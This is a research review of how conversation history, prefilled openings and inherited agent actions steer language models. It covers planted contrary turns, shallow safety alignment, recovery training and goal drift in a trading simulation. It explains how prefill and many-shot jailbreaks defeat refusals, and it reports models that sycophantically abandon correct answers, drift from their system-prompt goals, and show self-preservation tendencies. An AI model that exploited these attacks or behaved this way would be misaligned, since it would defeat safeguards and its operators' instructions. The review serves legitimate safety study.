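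Unlike either of these studies, Camassa and Shiller set examples against an instruction. The translation test with planted French replies is one of 13 conditions in their main experiment. Five are fixed-output conditions, in which the model must give the same words whatever the question. In the neutral one, the model is instructed to answer "USA" and the planted turns contain "EU". The other four use statements about the shape of the earth or about liking to be helpful. The remaining eight conditions are task-based and require a full reply: a translation, an answer in a casual or formal voice, code in Python or JavaScript, or an answer that expresses a liking or dislike of being helpful. Except for the neutral condition, every pair runs in both directions.

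The system prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant, and the instruction comes in the first user message. The test therefore measures whether the model follows a user's request when the conversation appears to show the assistant ignoring it. It provides little evidence about the special standing that developers try to give system prompts.

Averaged over all models and history lengths, the instruction-following rate was 27% in the fixed-output conditions and 43% in the task-based ones. These averages weight short histories heavily, because half of the twelve history lengths have eight planted turns or fewer. A model that always followed the instruction after one or two planted turns, but never after more, would score 17%.

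To compare training stages, Camassa and Shiller ran three checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct that share the same base weights.

| Instruction-following rate | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-output, one planted turn | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Fixed-output, average over all lengths | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Task-based, one planted turn | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Task-based, average over all lengths | 0.04 | 0.22 |

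After SFT alone, a single contrary turn made the model break the instruction more than half the time. DPO largely fixed this. RLVR brought no further improvement, as the averages stayed at 0.11 and 0.22 and the curve in the task-based conditions was identical.

The repair did not last long as the history grew. In the fixed-output conditions, about half of the gain in the average comes from the one-turn case, and all three checkpoints were at zero by 16 turns. In the task-based conditions, the rate fell to 50% at one planted turn before DPO and at three after it. This delay resembles the one Anil and colleagues found when they trained Claude models against many-shot jailbreaks. Camassa and Shiller recorded which answer the model gave, not how probable it was, so their data can't show whether DPO also changed the slope. A delay of two turns makes very little difference for an agent with hundreds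 of steps behind it.

It is a little surprising that RLVR did nothing in the planted-turn test, because part of Olmo's reinforcement learning directly rewards following instructions. Ettinger and colleagues report scores by stage for the related 7-billion-parameter Think model. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits, it scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the harder IFBench, the scores were 30.0, 28.3 and 41.6. This is almost the opposite of the planted-turn result, where DPO helped and RLVR did not. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and type, but it suggests that meeting a constraint in a fresh prompt is a separate ability from following an instruction that conflicts with the model's own earlier turns.

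The other comparison within a family is between two 70-billion-parameter Meta models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. In the fixed-output conditions, Llama 3.1 followed the instruction 89% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 followed it 99% of the time. After fifty planted turns, those rates were 49% and 95%. Both models did worse in the task-based conditions, averaging 57% and 70%, and Llama 3.1's rate there was close to zero by fifty turns.

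Camassa and Shiller attribute the difference to more instruction tuning in the later release. That may be right, but the comparison can't separate instruction tuning from everything else Meta changed between the two models. It also doesn't explain the larger puzzle of why even Llama 3.1 did so much better on fixed outputs than any model from another company. Camassa and Shiller mention the chat format, the training data and training on system prompts as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

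### Trained values can help or hurt

Post-training also gives models preferences about what to say, and these mattered a good deal for some models. Across all models, an instruction to say "I love being helpful" was followed in 32% of trials when turns in the context said the opposite, compared with 18% for the reverse instruction. When the statements were about the shape of the earth, models followed the instruction to say the true one in 33% of trials and the false one in 23%.

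Claude Opus 4.6 showed by far the largest gap, following fixed-output instructions in 87% of trials when they agreed with its training and in 6% when they conflicted with it. Its average over all five fixed-output conditions was 49%, which implies a rate of about 60% for the neutral choice between "USA" and "EU". Agreement with trained values therefore raised its resistance by about 27 points, and conflict lowered it by about 54.

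The 6% probably overstates how much the model was copying, because the planted turns in those trials say what Claude would be inclined to say anyway. If the instruction is to call the earth flat and the model replies that it is round, the test counts this as following the pattern, though the model might have said so without any planted turns. Every conversation had at least one planted turn, so there is no baseline to check this against.

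The effect also varies widely between models. In the task-based conditions about helpfulness, Opus 4.6 had a gap of one point, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 48 points in favour of the instruction that matched its training, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a 51-point gap in the opposite direction. In the fixed-output conditions, seven of the 13 models had a gap of three points or less, several of them because they almost never followed the instruction in either direction.

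Where this kind of resistance works, it is what a strong prior would produce. It helps against a history of harmful answers, because the training and the instruction then favor the same behavior, but it doesn't help with the many instructions on which a model has no trained preference. For example, an agent told to write dates in one format when its log is full of dates in another has no trained preference to rely on, like a model choosing between "USA" and "EU".

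### Varied replies are harder to copy

The task-based conditions differ from the fixed-output ones in at least two ways. The model has to read the question to answer it, and its replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these differences with two further tests on three models. In the first, the model has to read the question, but its replies barely vary. It sorts each question into "science" or "humanities" and answers with that single word, while the planted turns always say "economics". In the second, the replies vary, but the model doesn't need to read the question. It ignores the question and writes one to three sentences about an animal while the planted turns are about geography, or the reverse.

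| Instruction-following rate | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word ("USA") | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| One-word classification | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Random facts about geography | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Random facts about animals | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Average of task-based conditions | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, having to read the question increased resistance only slightly, while writing varied sentences on an unrelated subject raised it to the task-based level or well above it. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output explains the gap between the two groups of conditions.

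Llama 3.3 is an exception, because varied output made it less resistant. Its rates on random facts were 0.51 and 0.73, well below its rate for a fixed word. Those rates are also far below the ceiling, although the paper describes the model as too close to the ceiling to show an effect. Meta's training seems to have made Llama unusually good at repeating a phrase on request, which helps less when each reply has to be new. The test also doesn't separate variety from length, because the varied replies were whole sentences and the others were single words.

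Camassa and Shiller suggest that two processes compete inside the model. Some attention heads copy whatever followed similar text earlier in the context, while other parts of the network represent the task more abstractly. When all the earlier replies are the same word, the pattern is easy for the copying heads to continue. The study included no analysis of the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis.

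*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers some support from a setting closer to agents. It examines why small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and splits the change in the call's log-probability into the effects of literal copying and of the feedback's meaning. In six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, copying accounted for 9 to 22 natural-log units and meaning for 2 to 4. The error message had to quote or follow the failed call, so the model saw the wrong text again. Larger models may make better use of an error message's meaning.

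Camassa and Shiller see their result as mildly good news because replies in real use vary, so fixed-output tests may make models look weaker than they are. That seems fair for chat, but it is less clearly true of agents, whose tool calls are often short, rigid and nearly identical from one step to the next. An agent that has called the wrong function thirty times may be closer to the "EU" condition than to the translation one.

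### Why the findings do not conflict

The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B learns too little from some examples and too much from others. In *Spectrum Tuning*, its loss on examples of opinions and other unfamiliar distributions was higher than the base model's in every comparison. In the planted-turn study, it stopped following a fixed-output instruction after three contrary turns and a task-based instruction after four.

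Part of the explanation is that some examples determine the next answer more clearly than others. Twenty survey answers are weak evidence about the next one, so using them well means shifting several probabilities by modest amounts, which a model that has become overconfident does badly. Twenty replies of "EU" form a pattern so plain that a model can copy it without any judgement about a person or a style, and overconfidence doesn't prevent that.

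Examples also have less pull where post-training has given a model firm habits, as it does with opinion and tone. No developer trains a model to prefer "USA" to "EU", so examples have no such habit to overcome in that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted examples strongly when its trained values supported the instruction, and much less when they did not.

Finally, the model should use both the description and the examples in the survey tasks, where they agree, but ignore the examples in the planted conversations, where they conflict with the description. On this evidence, ordinary post-training weakens the use of examples in some cases where it would help and leaves much of the copying in place where it does harm. Adding more one-sided training to fix the copying might well make both problems worse.

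### What one model family can prove

The Olmo checkpoints are fairly good evidence that something in the DPO stage, either the method or the data, made this model resist the examples longer. They don't show what SFT did, because Camassa and Shiller did not test the base model, which might have followed the instruction more or less often than the SFT checkpoint.

A study of a different behaviour shows that the effect of a training stage can depend heavily on the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed there after RLVR. The planted-turn study found the same pattern by stage, but this pattern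 doesn't establish that DPO itself makes models sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues then changed the data. In nearly half of Olmo's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer comes from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B. The large model is 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to an objection. Trained on these pairs alone, Olmo gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers kept the method and prompts the same but reversed the labels, so that Olmo learned to prefer the tiny model's answers, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

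A second pipeline, used for the Allen Institute's earlier Tülu 3 models, supports the same conclusion. Its official DPO stage slightly reduced this behaviour, but when Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The method also matters, because SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. DPO seems to pass on the differences between the two teachers, including differences that nobody chose them for.

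Inspecting the data would not have revealed this. Only 4% of the preference examples had more than one turn, and a search found eleven in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the bad behaviour. The improved resistance to planted turns could have arisen in the same hidden way, if the larger teacher followed instructions better than the smaller one. Camassa and Shiller did not reverse the labels, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

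The two findings may have a common cause. DPO on these pairs might have taught Olmo to give the user's words more weight than the assistant's, which helps when the assistant was wrong but does harm when it was right. A model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects sides with the user against its own earlier turn, and so does a model that returns to Russian after several French replies. This explanation is speculative, since one result comes from a 7B model and the other from a 32B model. It could be tested by running both measures on each of the reversed-label models.

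Other work on open pipelines also finds that the effect of DPO depends on its data. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied which passages a model relies on when it answers from supplied text. SFT made all four of their Llama and OLMo 2 models rely more on easy passages, such as short ones or ones that share words with the question. DPO then undid the preference for shared words in a 1B Llama model and strengthened it in an 8B one. The two models had trained on different preference pairs, and the direction of the change broadly followed whether the preferred or rejected answers had more of the feature. RLVR mostly preserved DPO's effects.

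The stage at which a change appears can also depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the two 7B lines of Olmo 3, which go through the same three stages with different data. The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at SFT and another 4% at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. The Think results alone would have suggested that SFT was responsible and that DPO had little effect. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tests how well OLMo 2 7B recalls information from its context, SFT reduced failures from 194 in 400 to 58, and the next two stages reduced them only to 48.

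Camassa and Shiller's finding that RLVR adds nothing similarly depends on what they measured. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. The model showed this tendency on 19 tasks after SFT, 29 after DPO and 9 after the full run of RLVR. Partway through RLVR, at step 125, the count was still 27, so an experiment that ended there would have found little change from DPO.

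*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that the Tülu 3 models had picked up in SFT and found no simple pattern in how DPO and RLVR changed them. Both strengthened some habits and suppressed others, but generally did not remove them. Chance also plays a part. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that the random order of the post-training examples alone accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded.

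The rise from 0.04 to 0.22 in one model therefore needs to be replicated before we can conclude much about DPO in general. Tülu 3 would be a good model to test first, because its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints are all public and its preference data come from a wider mix of models. If DPO also helped there, the method would become a more likely explanation, while a failure to help would suggest that the two Qwen teachers were responsible for the rise.

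## Why do prefilled openings work, and can training make refusals last beyond them?

A prefill can steer a model without any earlier examples. Many chat models that refuse nearly every harmful request will continue a harmful answer if someone else writes its first few words.

The usual explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Refusals tend to start with one of a few stock phrases, and once a reply has started that way, the model completes the refusal through ordinary prediction. If training has mainly made those phrases more likely, prefilling a different opening skips the part of the reply that training changed.

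### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this problem shallow safety alignment and gave the first detailed evidence for it, using now-outdated Llama 2 and Gemma models. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also tested base models, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote its own opening, but to between 2% and 16% when its reply had to start with a refusal phrase. A model already learns from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun.

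To find out where in a reply safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned model with its base model one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

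Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{<k}$ is the part of a harmful answer that comes before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. $D_k$ is zero when the aligned and base models make identical predictions. In both model families, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. So after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

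A model like this can still look very safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token $h_1$ times the probability of the rest given $h_1$. Training can bring this product close to zero by making $h_1$ very unlikely, while leaving the second factor unchanged. A prefill supplies $h_1$, which sets the first factor to one, so the probability of the harmful response then equals the second factor.

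### Why training stops so early

Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training data doesn't teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies it wrote itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

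Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the training signal weakens after the start of a refusal. In SFT, the signal on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal $p$ may be 0.02, so the signal is almost at its maximum. If $p$ is 0.99 by the twentieth token, because the base model already predicts how refusals continue, the signal is almost zero. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO, assuming that the base model becomes nearly certain of each later token. In their measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to about 0.5, so the signal weakens at later positions without vanishing. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of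 Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that decays along the reply.

### The model still recognizes the request as harmful

A prefill can stop a model from refusing even when the model still represents the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, a short prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Yet the probe rated the requests that the model went on to answer just as harmful as the ones it had refused. Part of this result is guaranteed by the setup, since the model processes the request before the prefill and later tokens can't change what it has already computed. But the experiment also shows that the harm signal was strong all along and still did not lead to a refusal.

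Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill. In a base model with no safety tuning, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill evidently has much the same effect on a model without refusal training, which suggests that it works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text rather than by disabling a safety mechanism.

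Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked internal signals of harmfulness and refusal through the prefill in newer small models, including Qwen3.5-4B and a small Gemma 4. Both signals weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal had not dropped that far. Restoring the refusal signal while the model ran, without retraining, made prefills much less effective.

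The problem also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that tokens fixed in the earliest passes strongly affect whether the answer is safe, even when they are in the middle of the answer. The effect was largest when they were at the beginning.

If models already recognize the harm, training only has to teach them to act on that knowledge in the middle of a sentence.

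### More of the same training does not help

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, compared two early open chat models that they class as safety-aligned (Vicuna-13B) and unaligned (Wizard-Vicuna-13B). Safety tuning gave no protection against prefills in this comparison, but the models are separate fine-tunes that may differ in other ways, so it isn't a clean test.

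The result also doesn't hold for every model. With six prefilled tokens, Xue and colleagues bypassed Vicuna-13B's refusals on 90.4% of one set of requests, but Llama 2 13B's on only 20.0%. Something in Meta's training must have helped, at least against short prefills. These rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can be very misleading. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rule gave a success rate of 73.1%, while a model that judged the replies gave 22.9%.

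In a better-controlled test, Lyu and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and fine-tuned it further on harmful requests paired with plain refusals. Prefills of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time, so more training on ordinary refusals evidently did not make the model's refusals last beyond a prefilled opening.

### Recovery examples

To make refusals last beyond the opening, Qi and colleagues trained the model on recovery examples, each built from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut $h$ off after $k$ tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and trained the model to produce $r$ from there. Ackerman and Panickssery later used the same idea against many-shot pressure, but with whole bad turns before the refusal.

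The full training objective mixes these examples with ordinary ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards refusing after the harmful fragment. $k$ is zero in half the cases, which makes the example a plain refusal, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half. The second term helps preserve the model's everyday behaviour by using harmless instructions $x'$ with answers $y'$ that the original model wrote. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful triplets.

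| Prefilled harmful tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Attack success after | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence at later positions also rose well above its former level. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account of the training signal, because the original model gives a low probability to a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer, so training on one produces a large correction. It also makes sense that a small number of examples was enough, if the model already recognizes harmful requests and only needs to learn to refuse partway through an answer.

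Xue and colleagues found that a similar pattern works without training when it appears in the context. When they showed Vicuna-13B example answers that begin by agreeing and then switch to refusing with a "however", prefills succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% when the examples were plain refusals. But the examples that switched to refusing also made most of the models they tested refuse many harmless questions.

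### Open models in 2026

Two years after this remedy appeared, prefills still worked on nearly every open model. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six providers for FAR.AI. Their main benchmark has 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The attack success rate approached 100% for nearly all the large recent models and was 75% for the most resistant one, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking.

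These percentages depend heavily on how Struppek and colleagues count. They wrote five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefill, which makes 115 tries per request, and counted a request as a success if any try worked. If each try independently had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 10% with five tries ($1 - 0.98^5$) and about 90% with all 115 ($1 - 0.98^{115}$). Tries on the same request are not independent, so the true increase is smaller, but it can still be large. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the five versions of the most successful kind of prefill together succeeded on about 32% of requests.

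The rule is suited to testing whether a determined person could get an answer. It doesn't measure how likely a model is to continue one particular bad opening, which is closer to what matters for an agent that encounters one by accident. However, the count is strict in another respect, because a reply counted only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, which is the right baseline for such a rule. Without prefills, DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so much of its near-perfect score under attack comes from weak refusals and repeated tries. Kimi K2 Thinking refused far more consistently without a prefill, so its rise is mostly due to the prefills. The success rate with the best single kind of prefill ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90%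 for several of the other large models, excluding Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Model size made little difference within families, and in one family the larger models were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues infer that resistance depends more on training data and alignment than on parameter count. This is plausible, but they did not compare training methods. Their evidence about size is also limited, because one success in 115 tries counts and almost every model therefore scores close to 100%, which makes a real difference between small and large models hard to detect.

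Developers of open models can't block prefills once people download the weights, so they have a particular reason to solve this problem in training.

### How far the deeper refusals reach

Qi and colleagues trained on harmful fragments of up to 100 tokens and tested on up to 40. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B almost never refused, while a version trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers counted only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that changed course later or in other words. Even so, recovery training seems to move the point of failure further into the reply without removing it, much as training against many-shot jailbreaks delayed those attacks.

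An intervention with no training did better on the same model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant turn into the middle of the harmful reply, Gemma refused between 79% and 94% of the time at 500 tokens. Safety training has evidently tied refusal so closely to the start of a turn that inserting this marker can make a model refuse partway through a reply. The marker appears at every step an agent takes, which ought to give the agent a chance to change course that a model halfway through a sentence lacks, though the many-shot results show that this chance is not always enough.

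Recovery training also depends on where the bad text comes. Lyu and colleagues trained models to recover from 50 harmful tokens at the start of a reply, then tested them on harmful words placed further along, after a refusal had already begun. They compared this with broader training, in which the harmful words could appear anywhere in a refusal and each update used the position from which the model found recovery hardest. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

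| Position and length of the harmful text | Trained on the start only | Trained on any position |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 25 tokens | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| At the start, 100 tokens | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Later in the reply, 25 tokens | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Later in the reply, 100 tokens | 34.3% | 5.9% |

The broader training largely closed the gap for text that comes later. It added no protection against long prefills at the start, and on Gemma 2 9B it did somewhat worse than the simpler training against 100-token prefills (29.2% against 22.6%). In both cases the protection weakened as the harmful text grew past the 50 tokens used in training. The learned behavior seems to follow the training examples fairly closely.

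Training can also change a model's predictions for later tokens without recovery examples. *SAVeR²* (2026), which rewards a model for reasoning about safety, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the model's answers to harmful requests and low on general tasks. This shows that the change extends deep into those answers, but whether the model would refuse after a bad opening needs a separate test.

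### Attacks that training did not include

Qi and colleagues also tested their model on two kinds of attack that don't fix the opening of the reply. On their main benchmark, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for one and from 54.9% to 11.3% for the other. These gains are real but much smaller than the gain on prefills. Zhang and colleagues found only marginal improvements when they tested the recovery-trained Gemma 2 on attacks that reword the request. One of these attacks succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the original model. The broader training by Lyu and colleagues cut the success rate of the strongest of four unseen attacks from 34.5% to 2.5%, but they compared their model with the original Llama 2, not with a model given the same amount of plain refusal training.

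Transfer in the opposite direction, from prompt attacks to prefills, is just as uneven. The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) targeted attacks in the prompt, but it also lowered the average success rate of prefills across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models ended at 5.5% or less, while Llama 3 8B stayed above 83%.

### Learning to take text back

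A refusal throws away the whole answer, which is wasteful if only one sentence of it was bad. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to issue a command to delete the last few tokens and then continue safely. The program around the model removes the deleted text before the user sees it, but the text stays in the model's context, so the model has to continue well despite it.

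The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models were trained on good answers with a harmful passage inserted, and learned to delete the passage and resume the original answer. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own replies, which a judge model scored. A safe reply or a successful correction received full reward, while an unnecessary deletion lost half a point.

Against an attack that introduces harmful material after a harmless beginning, the instruction-tuned models failed 68–81% of the time. Reinforcement learning for safety, without a reward for deleting text, lowered this only to 61–72%. The large drop came from SFT on the deletion examples, which lowered the failure rate to 3–6%. Adding the reinforcement stage left it at 3–7%, but that stage did help with plain harmful requests, where it cut the attack success rate from 14–17% after SFT to 1–2%.

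Sel and colleagues also report large gains on two kinds of attack that their training did not include, with attack success rates falling to between 1.0% and 4.7%. The size of these gains is uncertain because all four baseline rates match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues had published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not among the models Sel and colleagues say they trained.

The protection also depends on the deletion command. When the researchers blocked it, the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original 24%. Someone running an open model could block it too. Even when the command is available, an agent can use it to remove a sentence before anyone reads it, but not to recall an email it has already sent.

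### What deeper refusals cost in ordinary use

The measured losses in performance are mostly small. After recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat won 49.5% of comparisons against a fixed reference model, down from 51.8%. Sel and colleagues' models stayed within 0.3 points of their starting scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, though training each one took about 800 GPU hours. The loss depends heavily on the quality of the training examples. With an earlier recipe for the deletion data, which produced generic answers, the trained model won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned one.

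Results on unnecessary refusals are mixed. The recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused 12.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 14.0% for the original. Zhang and colleagues found more unnecessary refusals in the recovery-trained Llama 2.

A more serious problem is that later fine-tuning can remove much of this protection, and developers often fine-tune open models for their own purposes. Fifty steps of harmless instruction tuning reduced the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning reduced their model's safety less than the original's, but a model can do better than the original and still lose most of its protection against prefills.

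These tests also leave out the side effect most relevant to steering by context, which is that a model could learn to distrust any opening it did not write. In Qi and colleagues' training, every prefilled fragment was harmful and the right response was always to abandon it, while the harmless examples had no prefill. A useful model should continue a French opening when the user has asked for French, and break it off when its instructions call for Russian. Neither a test of general knowledge nor a count of unnecessary refusals would show whether training had made the model distrust both.

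## Do agents continue a course set by earlier actions in their history?

A prefill is usually only the start of a reply, whereas an inherited history records completed actions, often with lasting results such as shares in a portfolio or code in a project. Continuing those actions is normally right, so tests give the agent a history of actions that broke its instructions or harmed someone, and measure whether it changes course. Many agents do not, though this depends heavily on what the history contains and whether anything else in the context endorses it.

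### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the simulation used in much of this work. A language model manages a stock portfolio, and its system prompt sets its goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one of these goals. The agent then receives news stories and emails that contain arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it. Goal drift is a score from 0 to 1 that compares the agent's investments with those it makes when it receives no arguments against its goal.

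The researchers ran four models, all now outdated, with 20 random seeds. With an emphatic system prompt, three of them drifted mainly when they had to pursue the opposite goal as a temporary step and then return to their main goal unprompted. The longer this step lasted, the further they drifted.

Two variations tested what caused the drift. The first replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. The second replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues read this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, and this also counts as drift in the score.

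They also swapped histories between the steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least steady, GPT-4o mini. Claude's purchases never drifted after its own temporary phase, but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's history than from its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

### Newer models on an older model's course

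Menon and colleagues returned to the simulation in early 2026 with seven newer model variants and ten seeds per experiment. They measured drift at each step $t$ from the current portfolio:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal in the system prompt, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. For a fully invested agent, the score is the share of its money in stocks that serve the competing goal. An agent that has drifted can return its score to zero by selling those stocks.

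All seven variants showed zero or near-zero drift when they worked alone toward a profit goal under 30 steps of pressure to care about emissions. Many did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. In one test, they inherited 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure. In another, they inherited its 32-step temporary phase of cutting emissions, plus ten more steps in which it should have gone back to profit. A third test used each model's own history and changed its goal after 15 steps. The table shows whether each variant followed the right goal over the next ten steps.

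| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps of drift | After GPT-4o-mini's temporary goal | After 15 steps of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Some drift | Not consistently | No |
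| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | No |

Only GPT-5.1 passed every test. When the temporary phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking also recovered fully, and most models drifted less. The study compares finished models from four companies, so it can't show which part of GPT-5.1's training protects it. How well a model obeyed the system prompt in a separate test poorly predicted how well it resisted drift.

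The two "thinking" variants are the "standard" models with reasoning mode switched on, so training can't explain any difference within a pair. Reasoning mode usually helped, but after the 30 steps of drift both thinking variants typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. The standard variants also wrote out their reasoning, because the system prompt instructed every agent to do so before each decision.

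Much of the drift after a temporary goal came from agents failing to sell old investments. The models put each new budget into profitable stocks, as instructed, but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. In a run on its own history, Qwen3-235B named two stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell. Arike and colleagues had already found that agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

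Keeping the inherited investments is a failure, since the system prompt told agents to reallocate them. But the score makes this look much like pursuing the wrong goal. If an agent inherits 30 equal investments in the wrong stocks, then makes ten in the right ones and sells nothing, it scores 0.75, even though it bought only the right stocks.

Some of the drift may come from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues added a line to the original system prompt that explicitly extended the goal to money already invested. After the 30 steps of drift, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently with this line but not without it. For most of the other models, the line made little or no difference.

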